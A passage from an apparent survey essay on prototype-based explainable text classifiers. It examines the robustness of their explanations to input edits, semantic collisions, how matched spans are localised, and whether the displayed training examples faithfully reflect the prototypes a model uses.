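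In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a 2 starts out nearest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the noise is added, it is nearest to a prototype of a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the network still labels it 2. A user shown the nearest prototype as the explanation would see a 0 given as the reason for the label 2. Before the attack, nearly all test images were closer to prototypes of the right digit than to those of any other. Afterwards, the distances to the right digit and to the closest wrong one had almost the same distribution. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. That is nearly ten times the limit in the bird experiment, so the noise would probably be visible, though Zheng and colleagues describe the images as visually close. Text classifiers also compare whole inputs, so the lack of a location does not protect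 them from this kind of change.

### How far an edit moves a sentence vector

Fanconi and colleagues accept that the critique of the encoder's fragility extends to text. Among their own model's limitations, they note that text prototype networks still rely on an opaque encoder, so changes to the input can produce explanations that don't fit human understanding. Claudio Fanconi also worked on the critique of ProtoPNet. But the only evidence the paper cites for this limitation is the experiments on birds.

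Studies of text encoders alone suggest that the concern is reasonable and that the type of edit matters. *CDAE* (2026), which proposes a way to make sentence vectors more stable, reports that earlier studies found that replacing words with synonyms or dropping words can substantially change the vectors of pretrained models. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that most edits to whole words left the sentence vector near the original, while many edits to single characters moved it well away. Deleting a letter can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. The encoder also matters. In *When Claims Evolve*, encoders derived from large language models handled dialect and social-media typos better than others did.

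Whether a given shift matters to a prototype classifier depends on where the prototypes are. Suppose that an edit moves the text vector from $e$ to $e'$, a distance of $\delta$. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any prototype $p$ changes by no more than that:

$$\bigl|\,\|e'-p\|-\|e-p\|\,\bigr| \le \delta$$

If an edit moves the input's vector by $\delta$, its distance to each prototype changes by at most $\delta$. The nearest prototype therefore stays nearest if it is closer than the second nearest by more than $2\delta$. With prototypes at distances of 0.50 and 0.56, an edit that moves the vector by less than 0.03 cannot change which is nearest, but a larger shift might. Two studies of encoders could disagree about whether synonyms change a vector "substantially" and both be right, yet a developer could not learn from either whether the displayed example would change. Finding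 out would require comparing the shifts with the gaps between the distances to the two nearest prototypes in a trained classifier.

### Unrelated texts with high similarity

Other research starts from the match and looks for an unrelated text that produces it. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, studied semantic collisions, which are pairs of texts that are unrelated in meaning but that a model scores as similar. They had full access to the models they attacked, all of them pretrained transformers fine-tuned for a particular task. Some of their collisions were nonsense, and others were constrained to read more naturally.

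The paraphrase models accepted 97% to 98% of the nonsense texts as paraphrases of unrelated sentences. They accepted 98.6% of the natural-looking texts on one paraphrase dataset and 88.8% on the other. However, these models process both texts together, which a prototype classifier doesn't do. The model that picked the next line of a conversation from 20 candidates is a closer comparison, because one version of it encodes the two texts separately and then takes the dot product of their vectors. The model ranked the nonsense texts first 99.8% of the time and the natural-looking ones first 86.0% of the time. Its similarity score depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction, so collisions may be harder to find for a prototype classifier that uses cosine.

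Song and colleagues excluded the words of the original text and many words close to them, then checked whether the texts were unrelated using a separate automatic measure of similarity that ranges from −1 to 1. On every task, the average score was positive for genuine matches and negative for collisions. The measure also relies on a pretrained language model, so it is a weaker check than human judgement. For the nonsense texts, at least, reading the examples is enough to see that they are unrelated to the originals.

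If collisions of this kind exist for text prototype classifiers, a text could match a prototype strongly without resembling its displayed example. This would be the same failure as the head prototype on the bird's stomach, except that a user could easily spot a string of unrelated words in place of a restaurant review, while a bird photograph with added noise looks ordinary. Natural-looking collisions are the greater concern because users could miss them. Song and colleagues tried filtering out text to which a language model assigned low probability. The filter removed nonsense while rejecting little genuine text, but making it strict enough to catch 90% of the natural-looking collisions would have rejected between 14% and 95% of genuine text, depending on the task.

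Attacks of this kind depend on knowing the encoder. Collisions made for one model worked on another roughly 40% to 70% of the time when both came from the same pretrained model, and never when the first came from BERT and the second from RoBERTa. This gives little protection to a classifier that uses a public encoder unchanged, as Proto-Trex appears to, because an attacker can obtain the same encoder. The attacker could also learn from the explanations which training texts lie near the prototypes. Still, Song and colleagues did not attack a prototype classifier, and texts built to deceive a model are weak evidence of how often ordinary reviews or news items match a prototype without good reason.

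### What a prototype layer does for the label

Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Text Classification*, attacked text prototype classifiers. They built two kinds of classifier on BERT, ELECTRA and the encoder half of BART, one with an ordinary final layer and one with a layer of whole-sentence prototypes. In both kinds, they trained only the last layer of the encoder. The classifiers judged IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, sorted AG News items into four topics, and sorted Wikipedia articles from DBpedia into nine categories. Five attack programs replaced or deleted words and characters, or misspelled words, until a classifier changed a correct label to a wrong one.

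The researchers ran the attacks in two settings. In the targeted setting, each program attacked the classifier being tested. In the static setting, the programs attacked three other models. The researchers kept the edited texts that fooled all three and measured how accurately the prototype classifiers labelled them. They added an existing set of edited film-review sentences from AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial tests for language models.

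In the targeted setting, attacks succeeded less often against the prototype classifiers for every encoder, dataset and attack program. In the static setting, the prototype classifiers were more accurate in 93.7% of comparisons. The size of the benefit varied, as the static results for ELECTRA show. The first three rows average the results for the five attack programs.

| Edited texts from | Ordinary classifier | With prototype layer | Ordinary classifier trained on edited texts |
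|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 66.1% | 78.0% | 65.5% |
| DBpedia | 78.7% | 79.2% | 85.1% |
| IMDB | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| AdvGLUE | 44.3% | 65.6% | not tested |

These figures come from the best prototype classifier in each comparison. Sourati and colleagues tried 270 combinations of settings for each encoder, varying the distance measure, the number of prototypes and the strength of three terms in the training objective, and selected the most robust one. The ordinary classifiers were not selected this way, which favors the prototype classifiers because the best of many attempts will look better than a typical one. Averaged over all the settings, the prototype classifiers did better in only 31.2% of the static comparisons. In the targeted setting, they kept their advantage after averaging, as measured by how often attacks succeeded. So a prototype layer can make labels more robust if the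 developer tunes it for that purpose, but on the static tests, settings picked at random would more often have reduced robustness than increased it.

The text version of adversarial training used here trains an ordinary classifier on both clean and edited texts. Classifiers trained this way beat the best prototype classifiers in 71.2% of the static comparisons, though the training did not help ELECTRA on AG News.

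Sourati and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when they strengthened the term in the training objective that pulls training texts towards their nearest prototype. Developers include this term, which is much like ProtoPNet's cluster cost, because it makes prototypes more representative of the data and so easier to interpret. Classifiers with only two prototypes were also easy to fool, but beyond two, the number of prototypes made little difference.

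### Stable labels with unstable explanations

All these results measure how often an attack changes a correct label. By that measure, the noise that moved the head match to the stomach in the bird experiment would have a success rate of zero, and ProtoPNet would appear perfectly robust even though its explanations had become clearly wrong.

The arithmetic of a whole-sentence classifier also shows that a prediction can be stable when its explanation is not. Suppose the classifier has two positive prototypes and one negative prototype, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. A review has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the positive prototypes and 0.5 to the negative one, so the classifier predicts "positive", with logits of 1.1 and 0.5. If replacing a word with a synonym swaps the first two similarities, the logits and the predicted probability stay the same, but the user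 sees a different training text as the main reason for the prediction.

The final layer turns $m$ similarities into one logit for each of $C$ classes, so there are at least $m - C$ independent ways to change the similarities without changing any logit. With 20 prototypes and two classes, there are at least 18. An edit to the text can't produce every such change, because all the similarities depend on the same text vector. Even so, when a classifier has many prototypes per class, its explanation can change a lot while the label stays the same.

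Sourati and colleagues give three pairs of original and edited texts from DBpedia as examples, with the two prototypes that counted most for each text. In the first pair, the edit changes "Diocese" to "Bishop", and both prototypes and the label stay the same. In the second pair, the label stays correct, but the second prototype changes from one associated with people to one associated with creative works. They describe the prototypes as unchanged in both of these correctly labelled pairs, which their own table contradicts. In the third pair, the edit turns a Welsh saint into a street, both prototypes change from ones associated with people to ones associated with places, and the label changes too.

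The second pair is still poor evidence of an unstable explanation, because the edit turned a "professor emerita" into a "poet and scholar". A poet has more to do with creative works than a professor does, so the new prototype may reflect a real change in meaning. Sourati and colleagues checked that their edits preserved meaning by comparing the original and edited texts with a commercial text encoder, which gave an average similarity of 0.97. An average that high can evidently include edits that change a person's occupation or turn a saint into a street. The check also relies on an encoder to detect changes in meaning, although the reliability of encoders is part of what is in question.

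No published study appears to have measured whether a text prototype classifier displays the same examples after someone edits the input without changing its meaning or label. *SAGE* (2025), a related benchmark, compares a document's similarity to copies with missing letters, digits in place of vowels or shuffled sentences against its similarity to copies whose meaning has changed, but it tests encoders without prototypes. A study of prototype classifiers could make similar edits, have people confirm that the meaning survived, keep the texts whose label didn't change, and count how often the top displayed examples changed. It would also have to judge how much the new examples differ from the old ones. Replacing "the service was slow" with "we waited an hour for our food" loses almost nothing, but replacing it with a complaint about parking would give the user a different explanation of the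 decision.

Newer designs may make such stability easier to guarantee. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* proves robustness guarantees for one kind of prototype classifier. To help people who use the explanations, a guarantee would have to limit how much the individual similarities can change, because a guarantee that covers only the label still allows every rearrangement described above.

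### Traces of source and formatting

The compression experiment has a more direct counterpart in text than the noise experiment does. Texts carry many traces of their source, such as a news agency's name at the start of an article, a website's standard closing line, leftover formatting codes, quotation mark style, or capitalization. If one agency supplied most of the business stories in a training set, a classifier could learn to treat the agency's name as evidence of business news. A new business story might then match a prototype mainly because both texts open with that name, and removing the name from the new story could lower the similarity.

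Unlike a JPEG artefact, the agency's name would be visible in the displayed example, but a user probably wouldn't notice it. She would see two business stories side by side and probably assume that they matched because of their topic, just as users of the compressed bird classifier would have assumed that the match was about birds. Other traces are even harder to spot, such as a different kind of apostrophe or a double space. The tokenizer may remove such a difference before the encoder receives the text, but if it doesn't, the encoder can use it.

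Pretraining could make the match either more or less sensitive to small changes in the input. A pretrained encoder has processed text from many sources and may give little weight to a stray formatting code, but it may also have learned the style of particular outlets well enough to identify them. If training continues on a dataset in which outlet and label are correlated, the classifier can reduce its training error by using what the encoder has learned about outlets.

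Repeating the bird experiment on text would be easy. A researcher could add a source line to the training texts of half the classes, then compare the similarities and displayed examples for test texts with and without the line. Developers could also apply the same remedy by adding and removing source lines at random during training. Or they could delete the lines from every text, which the bird researchers couldn't do with compression artefacts because no simple rule removes them from a photograph. But deletion works only for traces that someone can list in advance. An outlet's habits of phrasing and sentence length run through the whole text, and a whole-sentence vector may encode them too.

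## Which part of a sentence made the match

An image model's explanation makes a claim about location, because users assume that whatever is inside the box on the photograph produced the score. That assumption is often wrong. A whole-sentence prototype has no box, so it can't mislead in this way, but the reader has to guess which part of the text matched. Several text models now indicate the part by highlighting words or matching smaller pieces of text, so they make claims about location too.

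### Why the box on a photograph can mislead

The software draws the box by enlarging ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores, as if each cell described only its own 32 by 32 pixel square. But every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so a cell in the last layer depends on a much wider area, called its receptive field. In a deep network, this area may cover the whole photograph. A high score in the cell over a bird's head therefore means that something in the wider area resembled the prototype, and the head may account for only part of the score.

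Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, blanked out the most strongly highlighted pixels, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the prototype's similarity score remained. If those pixels had produced the score, it should have dropped sharply. For ProtoTree on bird photographs, an average of 98% remained for the prototypes' own source images and 95% for test images. When they instead chose the pixels with prototype relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network's layers to the input, 77% and 65% remained. The two methods differed less for ProtoPNet, probably because its training photographs were cropped around the bird and left less background to highlight by mistake.

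A misplaced highlight can make a sound model look biased. With ProtoTree's own method, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matched test patches seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the highlighted pixels fell on the bird. With relevance propagation, both figures were 0.5%. A user who trusted the default display would have concluded that the model recognised birds by the branches they sat on. (The 5% threshold is lenient, so the lower figures show that the model used some of the bird, not that it ignored the branches.)

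A box can also be in the right place and still leave out pixels that mattered. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this spatial misalignment. If $s(x)$ is a prototype's map of similarity scores for image $x$, the misalignment is

$$\Delta = \max_{\bar{x}} \|s(x) - s(\bar{x})\|$$

where $\bar{x}$ ranges over all versions of the image that differ from $x$ only outside the highlighted area. If nothing outside matters, $\Delta$ is zero.

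To estimate this, Sacha and colleagues took the best-matching prototype for each test photograph of a bird and searched for changes to the photograph outside the prototype's box that would lower the similarity score. They measured how far the score fell, how the changes affected accuracy, and how much the box moved, defined as one minus the fraction of the old and new boxes' combined area where they overlap.

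| Model | Fall in similarity | Change in box location | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% → 74.0% |

Because the changes were deliberately damaging, these results show how far the surroundings can affect a match, not how much they contribute to an ordinary one. The size of the receptive field seems to be a large part of the cause. When Sacha and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a VGG16 encoder, which has a narrower receptive field, the similarity fell by only 7.0%.

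The last row of the table shows their remedy. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area masked. A penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps. The researchers also covered random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The extra pass makes training take about 40% longer, but accuracy on unaltered photographs did not fall.

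### A whole sentence has no box to misplace

Xu-Darme and colleagues excluded models with full-image prototypes from their study because the relationship between a full image and its single vector is trivial. It is also trivial for a whole-sentence prototype, since no words lie outside the matched text. $\Delta$ is therefore zero, and the localisation critique doesn't apply.

The reader is no better off, though, as an example from Fanconi and colleagues shows. A film reviewer praises the "competent direction" and "excellent cast", and says they make up for a predictable outcome and a screenplay that skims over a character's development. The classifier's most important prototype for this review is "bright, intelligent, and humanly funny film", which doesn't mention direction, acting or plot. It might have matched the praise, the overall verdict, or just the clipped style of a critic's one-line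 summary. The same prototype is the most important one for a review that calls a different film a hilarious guilty pleasure, and that match could be due to the humour.

Suppose two classifiers both give the mixed review a similarity of 0.70 to this prototype, and we then delete parts of the review. The numbers are invented.

| Text given to the classifier | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
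| Whole review | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Without the praise | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Without the complaints | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Classifier A matched the praise, and the complaints lowered the similarity. Classifier B's similarity hardly changes when either is deleted, so it must have matched something that remains after each deletion, such as style. The two classifiers will treat the next review differently, but both explain this one by displaying the same example with the same score. Both explanations are accurate, but the user can't tell from them which classifier she has.

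The learned similarity weights described earlier don't solve this problem, because they define similarity for all texts and don't identify which words mattered in a particular text. Displaying a better example wouldn't solve it either, since any natural sentence has several properties that the input might share.

### Removing words one at a time

Fanconi and colleagues find the important words by doing to the review roughly what the table above does, but word by word. Their procedure for a given input and prototype is as follows:

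1. Delete each token of the input in turn, encode what is left, and compute its similarity to the prototype.
2. Permanently remove the token whose deletion lowered the similarity most.
3. Repeat with the shortened text until ten tokens are gone.
4. Treat the total fall in similarity as the whole match, and highlight the smallest set of removed tokens that accounts for at least 75% of it.

If the first five removals lower the similarity by 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the other five change nothing, the total drop is 0.40. The first two tokens account for 0.30 of that, or exactly 75%, so the software highlights those two.

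The same procedure works on the prototype's text, with the input held fixed. This is useful because a prototype can match different inputs for different reasons, so the highlighted words in the displayed example can change with the input. The words highlighted for the review with the predictable ending might differ from those highlighted for the guilty pleasure.

Ten removals from a 20-token sentence require 20 + 19 + … + 11 = 155 encoder runs, and Fanconi and colleagues list this computation among the method's limitations. They also acknowledge their assumption that removing ten tokens erases the similarity between any two sentences. That may be reasonable for a one-sentence film review, but a ten-sentence restaurant review could still contain the same complaint elsewhere after losing ten tokens, in which case the 75% would be a share of a small part of the match.

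### What comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure

To test whether the highlighted words account for the model's behaviour, Fanconi and colleagues used two standard measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the whole text $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted words on their own, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

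$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. If a model assigns a 90% probability to a review being negative, 37% without the highlighted words, and 87% with those words alone, comprehensiveness is 53 percentage points and sufficiency is 3.

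The researchers compared the prototype classifier with an older network by Lei and colleagues, which explains its predictions by selecting words from the input. Both models classified film reviews as positive or negative. For the prototype classifier, the researchers took the three prototypes that contributed most to the prediction and highlighted the words that mattered most for similarity to them.

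| Measure | Prototype classifier | Word-selecting network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (points, higher is better) | 52.90 (51.79 to 54.12) | 19.12 (18.20 to 20.01) |
| Sufficiency (points, lower is better) | 2.63 (1.63 to 3.54) | 5.81 (5.07 to 6.58) |
| Accuracy | 82.65% | 73.84% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and they don't overlap on either measure. A fall of 53 points is usually enough to change the label in a two-class task, so the highlighted words matter to the prototype classifier's predictions. The low sufficiency score means the remaining words added little.

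The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. The procedure chose words whose deletion lowered the similarity to the main prototypes, and comprehensiveness measures how much deleting those words lowers a probability computed from the same similarities, so the search comes close to selecting for a high score. The two models also differ in accuracy and perhaps in confidence, and a probability that starts lower has less room to fall. The scores don't adjust for the number of highlighted words either, and deleting more words generally lowers confidence further. A stricter comparison would test several ways of choosing the same number of words, including at random, on the same classifier.

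Deleting words, such as a sentence's adjectives, also produces text unlike what the encoder learned from, so a change in the output may be partly due to the broken sentence. Xu-Darme and colleagues removed at most 2% of the image to avoid this problem, but a single word is already 5% of a 20-word review.

Even with these problems solved, the two measures would concern the label, whereas the question here is about a match. As in the earlier example of the synonym that swapped two similarities, deleting words could change the individual matches and leave $p$ where it was. To find out whether the highlighted words produced the match with prototype $p_j$, one would have to measure similarity directly:

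$$\text{sim}(x, p_j) - \text{sim}(x \setminus r, p_j)$$

Fanconi and colleagues use this quantity to choose words but don't report it as a result. Their test also covers only words highlighted in the input. No score measures whether the right words are highlighted in the prototype, and a reader needs both sets of words to see what was similar to what. If the highlighted words are "excellent" in the review and "intelligent" in the prototype, she can't tell from either measure whether the classifier matched them as compliments or as words about ability.

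### Matching a span instead of the whole text

Word removal explains the decision afterwards without changing the classifier, whereas ProtoLens (Wei and Zhu, 2025) locates the matching span as part of the decision. The model first splits the text into short runs of words (runs of five worked best) and encodes each run separately. For each prototype, it computes the cosine similarity to every run, and a small neural network uses these scores to predict one or more regions of interest, each with a centre $\mu$, a width $\sigma$ and a weight. The model takes the region with the largest weight, extracts the span from $\mu - \sigma$ to $\mu + \sigma$, encodes that span again on its own, and compares the result with the prototype. A logistic regression turns the similarities into a label.

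Each prototype is therefore matched to its own span. In one favourable review of a crime comedy, "highly entertaining flick" matched a prototype for entertaining films at 0.708, and a phrase about great actors matched a prototype for good acting at 0.730. A reader can see which phrase matched which prototype, which would not be possible if the model had compared the whole review with one training text.

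Other pairs are less clear. In a negative review of a disaster film, the phrase "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" matched a prototype at 0.676. The training sentences that Wei and Zhu display for that prototype include "I had to force myself to sit through it" and one from a viewer who stopped halfway. The matched phrase doesn't sound unhappy by itself, and it describes finishing a film. In the same review, "there was no character development" matched a prototype that Wei and Zhu describe as disappointment with character development. But the sentences displayed for that prototype call films boring, stupid, slow and predictable, and none mentions characters, so the description fits the matched phrase better than it fits the prototype. Shorter passages have fewer ways to be alike, but even five-word phrases can still be similar in topic or tone.

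The main experiments measure accuracy. ProtoLens reached 90.3% on IMDB film reviews, compared with 87.1% for ProtoryNet and 86.3% for ProSeNet, and also beat both on six other datasets. The experiments show that a classifier can use spans without losing accuracy, but they don't test whether the displayed span was responsible for the match.

The design provides some of that assurance, since the second encoding receives only the span. Comprehensiveness would be a poor test of the rest, because it measures whether the model needed the highlighted words, and a model can use words that it doesn't need. For example, a review might contain two equally harsh complaints about slow service. If ProtoLens highlights one and a tester deletes it, the model can select the other and score it almost as highly. The probability then barely changes, so comprehensiveness is close to zero even though the highlighted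 span produced the original score.

### Matching one clause at a time

In *ProtoSiTex*, Nareti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) split each sentence at punctuation such as commas and semicolons because one text may need several labels. "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" becomes two clauses, and the encoder gives each its own vector. To explain a prediction, the software links each clause to its nearest prototype by cosine similarity. It then shows the training clauses closest to that prototype and a summary of them written by a large language model.

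The label scores come from a different calculation. Each prototype collects information from all the clauses in the text through attention, a mechanism that takes a weighted average. For prototype $i$, a single attention unit computes

$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed version of the vector for clause $j$ and the shares $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. A further network turns the combined output of several such units into label scores for the prototype. Each clause then takes the scores of its nearest prototype, and the model adds these up, with a cap, to get the labels for the text.

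Suppose that the prototype nearest to the clause about the view has attention shares of 0.6 for that clause and 0.4 for a complaint about the staff. Its label scores then depend substantially on the complaint, but the reader sees only the clause about the view linked to the prototype, much as a user of ProtoPNet sees only the box. Nareti and colleagues call the model semi-interpretable partly because people can't inspect its attention and aggregation steps. When they replaced attention with plain cosine similarity, performance on hotel reviews fell, so bringing the calculation closer to what the reader sees would reduce performance.

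ProtoSiTex reached 96.57% accuracy on IMDb, compared with 96.34% for its encoder, RoBERTa-Large, without prototypes. For their new collection of 3,002 hotel reviews, Nareti and colleagues had people mark the phrases that justified each label. These marks can be used to test plausibility, meaning whether the model identifies the same evidence as a person would. They can't establish faithfulness, since a model may reach the right label from other words. The main paper reports classification scores, and an online supplement covers fidelity.

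Nareti and colleagues discuss an error on a hotel review that praises a "spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls". People labelled the phrase for both room and location, but the model gave only the room label. They attribute the error to prototypes with overlapping meanings. The splitting rule may also have contributed, because the phrase contains no punctuation and so the room and the view share one vector and one nearest prototype. As with a whole-sentence prototype, the match doesn't show which part of the text produced it.

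In another error, the model linked the clauses of a film review to the right prototypes but mislabeled the review as a whole. Nareti and colleagues say the explanation still reflects the path to the decision. But they also say the mistake arose when the model combined the clauses, and the displayed links don't show that step.

### Whether context brings the misplaced box back

The critique of the image models arguably applies to any attempt to localise a match in text. In BERT and similar transformers, each token's vector can draw on every other token from the first layer onward, so its receptive field is the whole text. If a classifier encodes an entire review, compares each token's vector with the prototypes, and highlights the closest token, the highlighted word might be "dull" even though much of the similarity came from the rest of the review. A narrower receptive field reduced the problem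 for ProtoPNet, so the problem is likely to be severe in a transformer.

One objection is that a word's meaning depends on its context, while the look of a bird's head doesn't depend on the branch behind it. "Never" changes what "dull" means in "never dull", so a good encoder should give "dull" a different vector there than when it appears alone. The influence of other words on a token's vector is therefore not a defect in itself, but an explanation that highlights "dull" and leaves out "never" is misleading.

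The argument also applies unequally to the three methods, none of which locates the match from a token's vector alone. Word removal deletes words from the input and encodes the remaining text again, so its scores include any effect a word had on the meaning of its neighbours. It would probably highlight "never" too, because deleting that word would change the vector greatly. But it can't show that the two words work as a unit, because it scores them one after the other.

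The critique applies least to ProtoLens. Sacha and colleagues penalised their networks for using anything outside the highlighted area, whereas ProtoLens cuts the span out and encodes it alone, so the surrounding words can't enter its vector. But they can still affect the result. The small network that places the span uses scores from the entire text, so an edit elsewhere could move the span. The model also rescales the similarities, apparently by dividing each by a kind of average over all the prototypes, which lets the other spans affect this one's score. In Wei and Zhu's 2024 description, the span also has soft edges, so words just beyond its core count partially. If the software displayed only the core, the explanation would omit some of the matched text.

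Of the three, this critique applies most strongly to ProtoSiTex. It encodes clauses separately, but attention mixes them before the model assigns label scores, so the words shown beside a prototype may not be the ones that determined its labels.

Isolating a span can remove context that determines its meaning, a problem that masking a photograph does not have. If a reviewer writes "nobody could call this a highly entertaining flick", a model that extracts "highly entertaining flick" and encodes it alone will treat it as praise. ProtoryNet had trouble with the one-word sentence "Unbelievable!" for the same reason. A designer who lets context into the vector risks highlighting too few of the words that made the match, while one who keeps it out risks misinterpreting the highlighted words. Longer spans reduce both problems but make it harder to see what matched.

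The benchmark for image models could be adapted to measure how much this matters. A researcher would keep the highlighted words, replace the rest of the review, and record whether the similarity, the highlighted location and the ranking of the prototypes changed. People would first have to confirm that the highlighted words still meant the same thing, because new surroundings can change their meaning. None of the three text papers includes such a test among its main experiments.

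## Whether the sentence shown is the prototype the model uses

Highlighting the words behind a match helps only if the displayed example belongs to a prototype that influenced the decision. The software may select a prototype that had little influence, or it may select an influential one but display a text that differs from it. A reader can't detect either error, because the displayed text is a real sentence from the training data and usually looks like a sensible comparison.

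### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a text generator trained on explanations people wrote gives reasons for a model's decisions. The reasons may read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. Where explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can persuade people even when the model's prediction is wrong.

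Prototype explanations look plausible almost automatically, so a reader's approval is weak evidence that the sentence shown had anything to do with the decision. For a sentence about a scandal that has "set off a feeding frenzy", ProtoTEx shows, among others, a training sentence about Americans who see an investigation as a witch hunt. The comparison is convincing because both sentences use loaded language, but many of the roughly 5,000 propaganda sentences in the training data would have looked just as convincing.

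### The claim that ProtoTEx is faithful by design

Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx's explanations "faithful by design". They argue that a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction, so explanations derived from the prototypes reflect how the model decides. They removed the constant term from that layer to make all the information pass through the prototypes. One term in the training objective pulls every prototype towards at least one training example.

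To explain a decision, the software ranks the prototypes by how close they are to the input. For each of the closest prototypes, it displays the training text whose encoding is nearest to that prototype. The explanation is faithful only if the decision depends only on the distances to the prototypes, the closest prototypes influenced it most, and the text nearest to a prototype represents that prototype accurately. The architecture guarantees the first condition, but the linear layer does not guarantee the other two, which concern the software that builds the explanation.

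### The closest prototype and the most influential one

*Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that both of those premises fail in ProtoTEx and proto-lm. The three researchers who developed proto-lm co-wrote the paper, so it partly corrects their own earlier work.

Their first objection is that the software ranks prototypes by closeness alone, although a prototype's contribution, $w_{cj}s_j$, depends on both class weight and similarity. In the earlier example with three prototypes, the software would display A's text first, even though A contributed only 0.45 to the "positive" logit and B contributed 1.20.

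Koulogeorge and colleagues don't report how often the two rankings disagree on real texts, which depends on how much the class weights vary. If all the prototypes of a class have the same weight for it, the closest of them also contributes the most. Xie and colleagues start proto-lm's weights at ProtoPNet's values of 1 and −0.5 and train with a very low learning rate, so the weights of a class's own prototypes may stay nearly equal and ranking by closeness may do little harm. The version of ProtoTEx that Koulogeorge and colleagues tested learns its class weights freely, so the two rankings can disagree more often. A third model in their study, ProtoPatient, which was designed to predict diagnoses from clinical notes, avoids the problem because it has one prototype per class and no class weights, so closeness alone determines each prototype's influence.

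### Negative class weights

Ranking by contribution is harder when some class weights are negative, because a model can then choose a class mainly by ruling out the others. Suppose that prototype C in the earlier example has a weight of −1.5 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", instead of 0 and 1.5. A harsh review has similarities of 0.2 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.7 to C. The logits are

$$\text{positive}=0.2\times0.5+0.1\times2.0-0.7\times1.5=-0.75$$

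$$\text{negative}=0$$

The classifier predicts "negative" with a probability of about 68%, but no prototype contributed to the "negative" logit. C determined the outcome by lowering the other class's logit, so a list of contributions to the predicted class would not show C's effect.

Koulogeorge and colleagues therefore forbid negative weights and rank the prototypes by their contributions to the predicted class. This helps less than it seems to, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to a prototype's weights for every class therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The table shows this for the original review, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. For any given text, the classifiers in all the rows produce the same probabilities.

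| C's weights for "positive" and "negative" | Logits | Largest contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1.5 | 1.65 and 1.05 | B, 1.20 |
| −1.5 and 0 | 0.60 and 0 | B, 1.20 |
| 2.0 and 3.5 | 3.05 and 2.45 | C, 1.40 |

The classifier in the last row has no negative weights, yet the ranking makes C the main reason for the label "positive", even though similarity to C favours "negative". A better measure is a prototype's effect on the difference between the predicted class $c$ and a rival class $r$:

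$$(w_{cj}-w_{rj})\,s_j$$

In every row this gives 0.45 for A, 1.20 for B and −1.05 for C. With more than two classes, the ranking can depend on which rival class the user asks about. Proto-lm doesn't need this correction after the repair, because Koulogeorge and colleagues set each prototype's weights for classes other than its own to zero.

ProtoTEx adds a further complication because its final layer multiplies the weights by distances instead of similarities. For example, a sentence might be at a distance of 0.3 from a propaganda prototype and 1.0 from a neutral one. The propaganda prototype has weights of 0.2 for "propaganda" and 1.2 for "neutral", and the neutral prototype has the reverse. The "propaganda" logit is 0.06 + 1.20 = 1.26, against 0.56 for "neutral", so the model predicts propaganda. The largest contribution comes from the neutral prototype, because the sentence is far from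 it. If the software displayed that prototype's text as a similar example, the user would wrongly think that the sentence's similarity to it led to the prediction. The new ranking fits ProtoTEx only if the display also distinguishes "because it is unlike this" from "because it is like this". The ban on negative weights was meant to avoid "unlike this" reasoning.

### A text that takes no part in the computation

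The other objection applies even when the software chooses the right prototype. For each prototype $p_j$, ProtoTEx and proto-lm find the training text whose encoding $S_i$ is nearest, and attach that text as a label:

$$\text{text of } p_j \leftarrow \text{text of } \arg\min_{S_i}\|S_i-p_j\|^2$$

The classifier still compares each input with $p_j$ and never uses $S_i$. A developer could swap the labels of two prototypes without changing a single prediction. Koulogeorge and colleagues call the distance between the prototype and its label's encoding the faithfulness gap:

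$$g_j=\min_i\|S_i-p_j\|$$

They plotted this distance for each prototype of proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets, SST5 (film review sentences rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive) and HoC (cancer research abstracts). No prototype had a distance of zero, but that proves little by itself, because a freely trained vector would almost never exactly match the encoding of a training text.

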